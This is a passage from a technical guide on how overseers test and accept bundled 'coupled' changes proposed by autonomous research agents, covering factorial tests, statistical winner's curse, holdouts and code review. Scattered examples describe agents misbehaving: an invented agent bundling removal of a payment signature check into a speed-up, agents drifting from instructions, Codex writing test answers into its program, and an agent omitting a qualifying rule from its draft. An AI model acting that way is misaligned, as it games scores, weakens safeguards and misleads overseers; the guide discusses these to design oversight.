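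Flags add code, and the program with every flag off may not behave the same as the incumbent. The agent should run both and compare them before testing anything else. It is also easy to forget to remove flags. Ten leftover flags give the program 1,024 possible configurations, most of them untested.

### When a part cannot run alone

Sometimes half of a coupled change crashes or does nothing on its own. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they separated the changes in their evolved agents, and dealt with it in two ways.

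One approach was to treat the pieces as a single part. In one agent, a function wrote reminders suited to the task, and a template inserted them into the prompt. Neither did anything without the other, so the researchers kept them together. Under the test described earlier, such pieces already count as one change.

The other was to write an adapter, a small addition that lets one part run without its partner but doesn't supply what the partner would have contributed. Another agent had gained a set of structured tools and a strategy for using them. Its original instructions told it to use a command line, which the new tools replaced. The researchers tested the tools alone by adding neutral instructions on how to call them, and tested the strategy alone by rewriting it for the old command line.

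An adapter may itself affect the score, so the agent should test the adapter on the incumbent if it can run there. The result also applies only to the part as adapted. The rewritten strategy raised the success rate from 27.4% to 32.0%, but the original wording might have done better or worse.

If neither method works, the agent should record that the version could not run and leave its score blank. A zero would make the interaction look enormous. Without a score for A alone, the agent can still compare the incumbent, B alone and the pair. If B does no harm alone, the agent doesn't need a coupled change, because it can add B first and A afterwards.

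### Running the combinations

The number of versions doubles with each part. The times below assume four runs of each version, one after another. Five minutes is the length of an autoresearch run, and 2.5 hours was the median in Safdar and Saadeldin's study.

| Parts | Versions | Time at 5 minutes a run | Time at 2.5 hours a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 40 hours |
| 3 | 8 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 80 hours |
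| 5, half-fraction | 16 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 160 hours |
| 5, all combinations | 32 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 320 hours |

Most projects can test every combination of two parts, and often of three. For five parts, the agent can run a half-fraction. A good choice is the 16 versions that contain an odd number of parts: each part alone (5), every set of three (10) and the full bundle (1). These are enough to estimate every main effect and all ten two-part interactions, provided that there are no interactions among three or more parts. The incumbent has none of the parts, so it isn't among the 16, and the agent should add it as a seventeenth version.

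The other half, the versions with an even number of parts, gives equally good estimates. But it leaves out the single parts and the full bundle, which the agent made predictions about.

A smaller plan for five parts uses 12 versions: the incumbent, the incumbent with each part added alone, the full bundle, and the bundle with each part removed in turn. It shows whether any single part can be removed, but it can miss a pair of parts that can be removed only together.

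*SciMARS* (Wu and Liu, 2026) describes a system that can run all four versions of a pair of changes. It improves a team of agents while the team works on a scientific problem. One editor revises the instructions for each agent's role, and another revises how the agents hand over information. The system runs the current team, then the team with each edit alone. If it decides to combine the edits, it also runs the team with both, because edits that help separately may not help together. A version with a third editor, for the team's shared memory, runs at most five of the eight combinations.

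The extra runs did not seem to hurt. The researchers compared SciMARS without the memory editor to a method that could revise roles and handovers in one proposal, and they gave both the same total budget.

| Tasks | Separate edits | One joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated discovery, with GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Scientific programming | 13 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| Using apps | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

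These differences are too small to show that testing the parts separately helps. Wu and Liu also ran each version only once per round, and acknowledge that a single run cannot establish what an edit caused. An agent that tests a coupled change should run every version, including the incumbent, more than once and in random order to guard against drift.

### Dropping parts and merging the rest

With two parts, the results usually fit one of these patterns:

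| Result | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Only the pair beats the incumbent | Merges the pair as one unit |
| One part alone does as well as the pair | Merges that part and drops the other |
| Each part helps, and the pair does better than either | Merges them as two ordinary changes |
| Either part alone does as well as the pair | Keeps the simpler part |
| Nothing beats the incumbent | Rejects both and saves the code and scores |

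Only the first pattern confirms that the two parts need each other. If the judgment that one version does "as well as" another depends on a small difference, the agent should choose the version with less code unless further runs show a clear difference between them.

The fourth pattern occurred in Wu and Liu's study, where a team of agents had to count cells in microscope images. One agent's last-minute rewrite replaced ten reasonable answers with zeros. The role editor told the agents to preserve working code and check the final numbers. The other editor made sure the last agent received the earlier checks and code. The average error was 78.0 before the edits, 6.2 with the role editor's change and 11.8 with the other editor's. The task allowed an error of up to 30, so either edit would have been enough. An agent that had proposed both as a coupled change could have dropped one of them.

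After dropping a part, the agent should delete that part's code and test what remains. A part that is only switched off may still affect the program, for example by using memory.

The agent then merges the remaining parts together. In Git, it can keep one commit per part on a branch and join the branch to the main program with a merge commit. The overseer can then read the parts separately but undo them in one step. Tools that revert one file at a time could leave part of a coupled change in place. If the agent used flags, it should remove them or replace them with one that controls the whole unit.

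The record should show whether each change depends on the other. In some pairs, A is harmful without B, but B is useful alone. The overseer can remove A by itself, but removing B means removing A too. The record should also include the scores of every combination and the version of the incumbent they were measured on, because later changes may alter the dependency.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is improving an image classifier. Each run takes five minutes, and the score is the percentage of images it labels correctly. The agent once tried doubling the number of layers and rejected the change. After 13 failures in a row, it proposes a coupled change with three parts:

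- A doubles the number of layers.
- B rescales the output of each layer to keep training stable.
- C raises the learning rate more slowly at the start.

The agent declares that A fails alone because training becomes unstable, and that B prevents this but slows each training step, which lowers the smaller network's score by up to half a point. It says C is also necessary because B cannot keep training stable at a high learning rate in the first few hundred steps. It predicts that C alone will make no difference, that A and B without C will do no better than the incumbent, and that all three together will gain at least one point. The overseer sets a minimum gain of one point.

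The agent gives each of the three parts a flag and checks that the program behaves like the incumbent with all the flags off. It then runs all eight combinations of flag settings four times each, in random order. This takes 2 hours and 40 minutes.

| Parts | Four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3, 79.6, 80.1, 80.4 | 80.1 |
| A | 78.5, 79.3, 78.6, 78.8 | 78.8 |
| B | 79.9, 79.2, 79.8, 79.5 | 79.6 |
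| C | 80.2, 79.5, 80.3, 79.6 | 79.9 |
| A, B | 81.4, 82.2, 81.9, 81.7 | 81.8 |
| A, C | 79.2, 78.4, 79.1, 79.3 | 79.0 |
| B, C | 79.3, 80.0, 79.4, 79.7 | 79.6 |
| A, B, C | 82.1, 81.5, 82.3, 81.7 | 81.9 |

Runs of the same version have a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, so the difference between two four-run averages has a standard error of about 0.25 points.

A and B do need each other. Each lowers the score alone, and together they raise it by 1.7. Their interaction is:

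without C: 81.8 − 78.8 − 79.6 + 80.1 = 3.5

with C: 81.9 − 79.0 − 79.6 + 79.9 = 3.2

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.36, so the interaction is clear in both cases, and C does not clearly change it. The training error also fluctuates with A alone but stays steady with A and B, as the agent's explanation implies.

The claim about C proves false. The agent predicted that A and B would not beat the incumbent without C, but they beat it easily. Adding C gains 0.1, well within the noise. Someone who had looked only at the first run of each version would have seen a gain of 0.7, from 81.4 to 82.1, and probably kept C.

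The agent deletes C and the flags, then runs the remaining pair and the incumbent four more times each. The new averages are 81.6 for the pair and 80.0 for the incumbent. The gain of 1.6 meets the overseer's minimum, so the agent merges A and B as one unit. The whole test has taken 40 runs, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. The record includes the table above and notes that A and B each lower the score without the other and that C had no measurable effect on this version.

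The agent can also declare changes coupled when they don't interact at all. If A alone had scored 81.8 and B had added nothing, A's earlier rejection would probably have been due to bad luck or to a change in the incumbent since then. In that case, the agent should merge A as an ordinary single change. The overseer shouldn't reject a useful change because the explanation for it was wrong, but may want to trust the agent's next explanation less.

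### Finding pairs worth testing

The agent in the example already had a pair in mind, but searching for one is harder. At five minutes a run, testing each of the 190 pairs among twenty ideas once takes 16 hours, and testing the 4,950 pairs among a hundred ideas takes 17 days. The table compares ways to shorten the search.

| Method | Tests for 20 ideas | Tests for 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 | 4,950 |
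| Pairs with a stated mechanism | A handful | A handful |
| Pairs among the ten nearest misses | 45 | 45 |
| Groups of four that cover every pair | At least 32 | At least 825 |
| Fitted model with every pair interaction | 211 | 5,051 |

**Stated mechanism.** The agent tests only pairs for which it can explain the dependency. This method takes the least work and makes the declaration easy to write, but it can't find a pair that nobody would have expected. A plausible explanation also doesn't guarantee that the changes will work well together. In Yang and colleagues' system, the agent must argue that two changes complement each other before it combines them, and few of its combinations beat the better of the two original models.

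**Near-misses.** The agent pairs ideas that only just failed. If A loses 2 points and B loses 3, the pair beats the incumbent when their interaction adds more than 5. If each loses 20, the interaction has to add more than 40. However, according to the survey of published experiments discussed earlier, changes with large effects are more likely to interact. The list should therefore leave out ideas that made no difference, and it might include a few large failures that a second edit could plausibly fix.

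The agent can pair old ideas only if their code still exists. *Pro² Agent* deletes the branch of a hypothesis that fails. The teams in *AutoScientists* keep a list of dead ends to avoid repeating them. Both practices make sense when the agent tests ideas one at a time, but an overseer who allows coupled changes should have the agent save rejected code. A dead-end list should block an idea only on the version where it failed.

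**Group tests.** The agent puts several ideas into one candidate and splits the group if it scores well. Testing a group of four checks six pairs at once. This works well for finding faults, since one bad pair is enough to crash the program, but less well for finding gains among rejected ideas. Suppose the baseline scores 100, every idea loses 2 points alone, and one pair adds 11 points when combined. A group of four that contains the pair scores 100 − 8 + 11 = 103, so the agent notices the gain. A group of ten that contains it scores 100 − 20 + 11 = 91, so the agent misses it.

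The agent can run a varied set of combinations and use regression to estimate each idea's effect and each pair's interaction. With 20 ideas, the model has a baseline, 20 separate effects and 190 interactions, so ordinary regression needs at least 211 runs, as many as testing the baseline, each idea and each pair once. The method saves runs only if most interactions are zero and the agent uses a form of regression that takes advantage of this. It also needs new runs, because an ordinary keep-or-revert log contains no run with two rejected ideas in it, so their interaction can't be estimated from it.

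For most projects, the first two methods are enough. The agent lists ten near-misses, says which of the 45 possible pairs it has reason to try, and runs each of those once. If a pair looks promising, the agent writes a declaration and runs the full test. One run is a good filter when the possible gain is large compared with the noise. Suppose the incumbent's true score of 100 is well established and each run has a random error of 2 points. A pair with a true score of 106 will beat 100 in 99.9% of single runs, while a pair whose losses simply add, giving a true score of 95, will do so in fewer than 1%.

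### Alternatives to a coupled change

An agent can also reach a better combination without putting two untested changes into one candidate.

One way to let an agent propose coupled changes is to develop several versions in parallel. *Epi* (2026) describes a research agent that can start a new branch from an earlier commit and compare the branches with the same fixed evaluator. Safdar and Saadeldin propose keeping a few incumbents with different designs, alternating between them, and bringing them together after a fixed number of experiments. Each branch gets only part of the budget, so three branches that split 90 experiments equally have 30 each.

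Branches help with an interaction only if they start from different versions. In the 106-point example, someone has to let one branch start from the version that scores 98, with A already in place.

A second way is to accept a worse version for a limited time. The agent keeps change A, which scores 98 against the incumbent's 100, and tries up to five further changes on top of it. If none scores above 100, it returns to the incumbent. Each experiment still changes one thing. This suits cases where A evidently needs another change but it is unclear which one. If B is already a likely candidate, testing A and B together is quicker. If B is one of 20 equally plausible ideas, five attempts have only a 25% chance of including it.

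A version can appear to beat the incumbent by the deadline through luck alone. Suppose none of the five changes has any effect, so every version's true score is 98, and each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The best of the five will score about 100.3 on average, which looks like an improvement. To check for this, the agent should rerun the best version alongside the incumbent before ending the detour.

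Yang and colleagues give an example of a temporary loss followed by a gain. Their agent combined parts of two recommendation models, which had scored 0.7789 and 0.7756 on a measure of ranking quality. The first attempt scored 0.7741, below both. The agent noticed spikes in the training error and added a normalisation step, and the second attempt scored 0.7800. An ordinary keep-or-revert loop would have discarded the combination after the first run. But the final score was only 0.0011 above that of the better original model, which is half the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same model (0.0022), so the gain could be chance.

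Their other results show why the agent should save its best version during a detour. Of the 189 experiments with several measured attempts, 59% improved after the first attempt, but 48% ended with a worse result than their earlier best.

A third way is to run single changes in parallel and combine the winners. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that runs changes in parallel but does not combine them. Its AutoResearch component, which is separate from Karpathy's project, typically tests four candidates at a time, each in its own copy of the code and all starting from the same incumbent. The system waits for every run to finish, keeps the best candidate if it beats the incumbent, and starts the next round from there. Waiting leaves some processors idle, but it means every candidate is compared with the same incumbent. The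 system found an improvement that held up on fresh data for 28 of 100 production models.

AutoResearch does not merge the winners automatically. If A scores 103 and B scores 105 in the same round, it keeps B, and A has to be proposed again later. If each candidate contained only one change, one more run with both changes would show whether they add up to 108, overlap or clash. But some AutoResearch candidates contain several changes. One of its best results, a 9.3% improvement in recommending connections, came from a candidate that changed the model's layers, sampling, training and the way it made predictions.

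Yang and colleagues provide the best figures on how often combining earlier results succeeds. In their longest-running setting, 302 of 308 combinations beat the company's original model, but most had inherited their gains from the models they combined. Only 6 of 139 beat the better of those two models, and 5 of 120 beat every earlier model in their line of descent. By comparison, 46 of 91 experiments that continued from a single model beat it.

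Noise makes the figure of 6 in 139 hard to interpret. A few of the six combinations may have won by chance, but the original models may also have been chosen partly for lucky scores, which would be harder to beat. An overseer can avoid both problems by having the agent rerun the stronger original alongside the combination and accepting the combination only if it wins.

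## Reviewing and accepting a coupled change

A coupled change can beat the incumbent in repeated runs and still be a mistake to accept. Testing every combination of its parts shows how each part affects the score, but not how it affects anything else.

### Harm outside the score

Suppose an agent is speeding up an online shop's checkout and is scored on how long an order takes. (This example and the next are invented.) The agent proposes three linked edits. The first keeps tax rates in memory, and the second merges two database queries that use them. The third stops checking the digital signature on the payment company's confirmation that a customer has paid. Together they cut the time from 400 milliseconds to 250. The tests pass because they use only genuine confirmations, but anyone who can forge one can now order without paying.

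Testing the edits separately would not help, because removing the signature check does make the program faster, and an agent that drops only the useless edits will keep that one. A person who read the third edit by itself would probably object, but in a bundle they see a 38% improvement and one description that covers all the edits.

A single-change rule would at least put that edit in its own commit. It helps less when each change is reasonable on its own. Suppose customers complain that password-reset links expire too soon, and an agent extends the limit from ten minutes to a week. A month later, another change copies all outgoing email to an archive that the support staff receive the next morning. Ten-minute links would expire before the staff saw them, and without the archive only the customer would see a week-long link. With both changes, a dishonest support worker can request a reset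 for any customer in the evening and take over the account the next day.

Each commit could have passed a careful review, because the edit that creates the archive doesn't mention passwords. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers needed to know about both the change and the code it connects to.

An overseer needs checks on each edit and on the whole system. For each edit, a reviewer checks whether it weakens a safeguard, and software can flag any edit to the code for payments, logins or permissions. For the whole system, tests attempt forbidden actions on the assembled program, such as placing an order with a forged confirmation or logging in with a link from the archive. These tests should run on every candidate, single or coupled, and the agent must not be able to edit them. The tests catch only the harms somebody anticipated, so a person still has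 to read the edits.

Some safeguards have their own measure, such as the share of fraudulent orders a filter stops. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that, in these cases, at least one target measure must improve by a minimum amount and no protected measure may fall by more than a set tolerance. The rule applies both limits to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a promising average from a few runs is not enough.

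If each accepted change may lower a protected measure by half a point, twenty changes can lower it by ten points without breaking the acceptance rule. *TAME* (2026) describes several statistical acceptance tests for self-improving systems and points out that none of them limits how far performance on any category of task can fall over a whole run. An overseer can limit this total loss by comparing each protected measure with its value at the start of the run, as well as with the incumbent's value.

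### Gains that are only luck

If an agent tries 700 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will keep 35 of them on average. That is more than the agent kept in Karpathy's two-day run, so the number of accepted changes alone isn't evidence that they work.

Many loops accept more than 5% of useless changes. A loop that measures both versions afresh and keeps the one that scores higher will accept half of them. The table shows the effect of requiring a minimum gain, expressed in standard errors of the measured difference. The third column is for a helpful change whose true gain is two standard errors. The last column is for the same change when the agent does four times as many runs of each version, which halves the standard error.

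| Minimum gain, in standard errors | Useless changes kept, of 700 | Chance of keeping the helpful change | With four times as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.64 | 35 | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 16 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 84% |

A high minimum keeps out nearly all the useless changes, but it also keeps out most of the useful ones unless the agent repeats its runs.

Luck also inflates the winner's score, as in the earlier example of a temporary detour, and the inflation grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the agent tests 45 pairs once each, none has any effect, and each run has a random error of 2 points. The best of the 45 will appear to beat a well-measured incumbent by about 4.4 points. If the agent tested only four pairs, the best would appear to win by about 2.1.

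Testing coupled changes leads an agent to accept more useless changes by chance, because there are so many possible combinations. Twenty ideas form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If all of these were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing, the agent would accept, on average, one single change, about 10 pairs and 57 groups of three.

Usually some of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for how much of its lead over the average candidate to believe:

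real share = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and *e* is that of the random error in each candidate's score. If both are 2 points, half of the lead is real. If *s* drops to half a point, as it might late in a run, only 6% is real.

Hu and Tang tested loops in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, and checked the results on 600 questions that the loops never used. When a loop chose between versions using the same 16 questions throughout, its final score overstated its accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. In loops that started from an already competent instruction and used 16 questions, scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

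Rerunning the best-scoring configuration helps only if the new average excludes the original run. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a system that learns to detect faked medical images, the best configuration scored 87.0. It averaged 79.3 over three runs, about the same as a version that did no learning, but that average includes the lucky first run. The other two runs scored 76.5 and 74.5, both below the version without learning.

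*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a stricter test that resembles a betting game. It compares the current version of the agent, the incumbent, with a changed version, the candidate, and counts only the questions that one answers correctly and the other doesn't. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the candidate is right, and shrinks by half when the incumbent is. The agent accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In runs with no large improvement to find, a loop that kept any change that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 changes, 72% to 100% of which brought no gain on fresh questions, while the betting test accepted almost no changes.

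That 5% applies to each candidate, so 700 useless ones could still produce 35 mistakes. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails if the agent first picks the best of several candidates or keeps reusing the same questions.

It is less clear that stricter tests lead to better final programs. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a test that counts losses on individual items more heavily than gains, and this test produced higher final scores than a simple loop in all 20 settings tried. But none of the rules Hu and Tang tested reliably beat the simple loop, and one strict test ended 7 and 12 points behind it on a question-sorting task. Strictness is easier to justify for coupled changes because they take more work to undo and there are few of them if the overseer caps their number.

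### Shin's auditable loop

A holdout can show whether a gain survives on data that the search never used. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adds a holdout to a loop based on Karpathy's, while keeping the written instructions, the single editable script, the fixed evaluator and the log of every attempt.

The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Shin ran three separate searches, 661 experiments in all, using data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, then scored the results on it. The table gives each method's typical error divided by the simple average's error, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

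| Method | Experiments | Changes kept | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method on the search data | | | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Run 1 | 232 | 42 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 61 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 46 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs beat every benchmark on the search data. On the holdout, Run 2's 49% reduction in error shrank to 19%, and Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Choosing between Runs 1 and 3 by their search scores would have selected the run that did worse on the holdout.

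The holdout has only 36 quarters, so these results are uncertain too. If Run 2's method were no better than the simple average, luck would still produce a lead this large about one time in eight. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from newer sources, Run 3's holdout figure improved from 1.089 to 0.962.

The log also showed the agents drifting from their instructions. Shin had asked for a way to tune one particular method and wrote, "Do not try to combine with other methods," but the same instructions suggested combining near-misses and trying "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. Run 2 ended up with a different method, which ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy and corrected for recent bias. Run 2 did best on the holdout, and Run 3, which stayed closest to the instructions, did worst. A holdout therefore can't show whether an agent did what it was told. Software can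 check which file the agent edited, but somebody has to read the log to see whether it kept to the intended method.

Controls like these may partly replace small steps. Shin's instructions did not limit how much of the script an edit could change, and the evaluator, log and holdout would work just as well for coupled changes. A holdout also exposes an agent that writes test answers into its program, as Codex did in the Quran verse experiment, because those answers don't help on new items.

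The controls are weaker at identifying causes. To find out why the runs differed, Shin had to compare versions with and without particular parts. Removing the bias correction from Run 2 raised its holdout figure from 0.811 to 0.990, so that one part supplied most of the gain. In Run 3, a late addition that blended in a second method improved the search score, but similar versions without it did better on the holdout. The controls also do nothing about harm that the score doesn't measure. The shop that accepts forged payments would be just as fast on a holdout, so the holdout would not reveal the problem.

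An overseer can therefore rely mainly on these controls when the agent's work stays in a sandbox and the overseer can discard it all, as with a forecasting script. For a program that people already use, each part of a coupled change still needs a separate commit and a separate review.

A holdout also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the overseer scores one version, asks for revisions and scores again, its scores start to guide the agent's search. One solution is to divide the holdout into portions and use a new one for each coupled change. Another is to tell the agent only whether a candidate passed, as one method described in *TAME* does. Holdout data can also leak to the agent. Shin warns that an agent with internet access could download it, and that a language model may have learned about the holdout period in training.

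A modest holdout is often practical. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of each loop on 64 unused questions, which used a tenth of the resources the search did. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

### What reviewers catch

Most research finds that people review large changes less well. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes two earlier studies that found this. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined Google's Chromium OS and found that reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when a change touched more directories. The number of directories predicted missed defects better than the other eight factors in the model.

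Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 proposed changes that each touched at least two files. Each extra file lowered the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%, which compounds to 60% for ten extra files. But changes of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, while very small and very large changes had higher rates. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a tiny change may give the reviewer too little context. The differences were modest, and a later bug fix doesn't prove that the reviewer missed something.

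These studies compare different changes, and large changes may simply be harder. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 28 developers reviewed the same code. Half received a new feature and a cleanup of existing code as one change, and half received them as two.

| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
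|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms but did not help the reviewers find more defects. Each of the 14 reviewers in a group had three defects to find, and both groups missed more than half of the possible 42. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, it suggests that dividing code into smaller pieces may not help much if the reviewer has just as much to read. A single-change rule divides an agent's work without reducing the total amount to review.

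The number of changes can overwhelm reviewers even when each one is small. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The company met its target after ten months. The number of proposed changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median change was still short, though it had grown from 35 lines to 61.

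The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that reverts miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that has become harder to maintain. A weakened signature check, for example, would not show up in the revert rate until somebody exploited it.

An overseer should therefore accept changes only as fast as reviewers can read them carefully. If an agent keeps 20 changes a night and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take five hours each morning. It may be safer to accept three well-documented coupled changes a week than to approve a hundred single ones without reading them. Reviewers should also start with the part closest to a safeguard. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

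### An acceptance checklist

The agent shouldn't decide whether its own change passes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent that, before seeing its results, wrote a rule for qualifying them. The agent then left the rule out of its draft, and a separate reviewer caught the omission.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, separate the two jobs. Their agent searches freely for better spacecraft controllers, but nobody credits a result until an audit has measured the random variation, rerun the best version with new random seeds and removed the agent's edits one at a time. For a coupled change, the reviewer can use a longer list:

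1. **Record.** The agent has supplied its declaration, a commit for each part and the scores of every combination, as described in the previous section.
2. **Edits.** The reviewer has read each part separately, then all of them together, and can explain what each does. No part touches the tests, the evaluator or the log.
3. **Whole system.** The exact version to be merged passes every safety test. Protected measures are within their limits, compared with both the incumbent and the start of the run.
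4. **Fresh runs.** The gain exceeds the overseer's minimum by more than chance would explain, without counting the runs that led the agent to choose this bundle.
5. **Search size.** The log shows how many other bundles the agent tried. The more it tried, the larger the margin it needs.
6. **Holdout.** The gain also appears on data that no earlier decision has used.
7. **Removal.** The reviewer has removed the whole unit from a copy of the program, and the copy still works.

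If a change fails on the fourth or sixth point, the agent can collect more data. If the reviewer can't explain a part, the agent should simplify it or leave it out.

A change that alters a safeguard, a permission, the monitoring or the means of undoing other changes should never be part of a bundle. It needs its own review, even if the agent says that another part of the bundle depends on it. An overseer should also refuse all coupled changes if nobody has time to read them, or if the scores are so noisy that the agent can't do enough runs to tell the combinations apart.

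Reviewers have the clearest reason to refuse a change when nobody can undo its effects, as with deleting customer records, sending payments or publishing private data. Testing such changes one at a time on the live system is no safer, because a single mistake can do permanent harm. The agent should rehearse on a copy, and a person should approve the change before it is made on the live system. Often the agent can postpone the irreversible part. For example, to change how a program stores its records, it can save them in both the old and new formats for a month, and ask permission to delete the old copies only after the new format has proved reliable.
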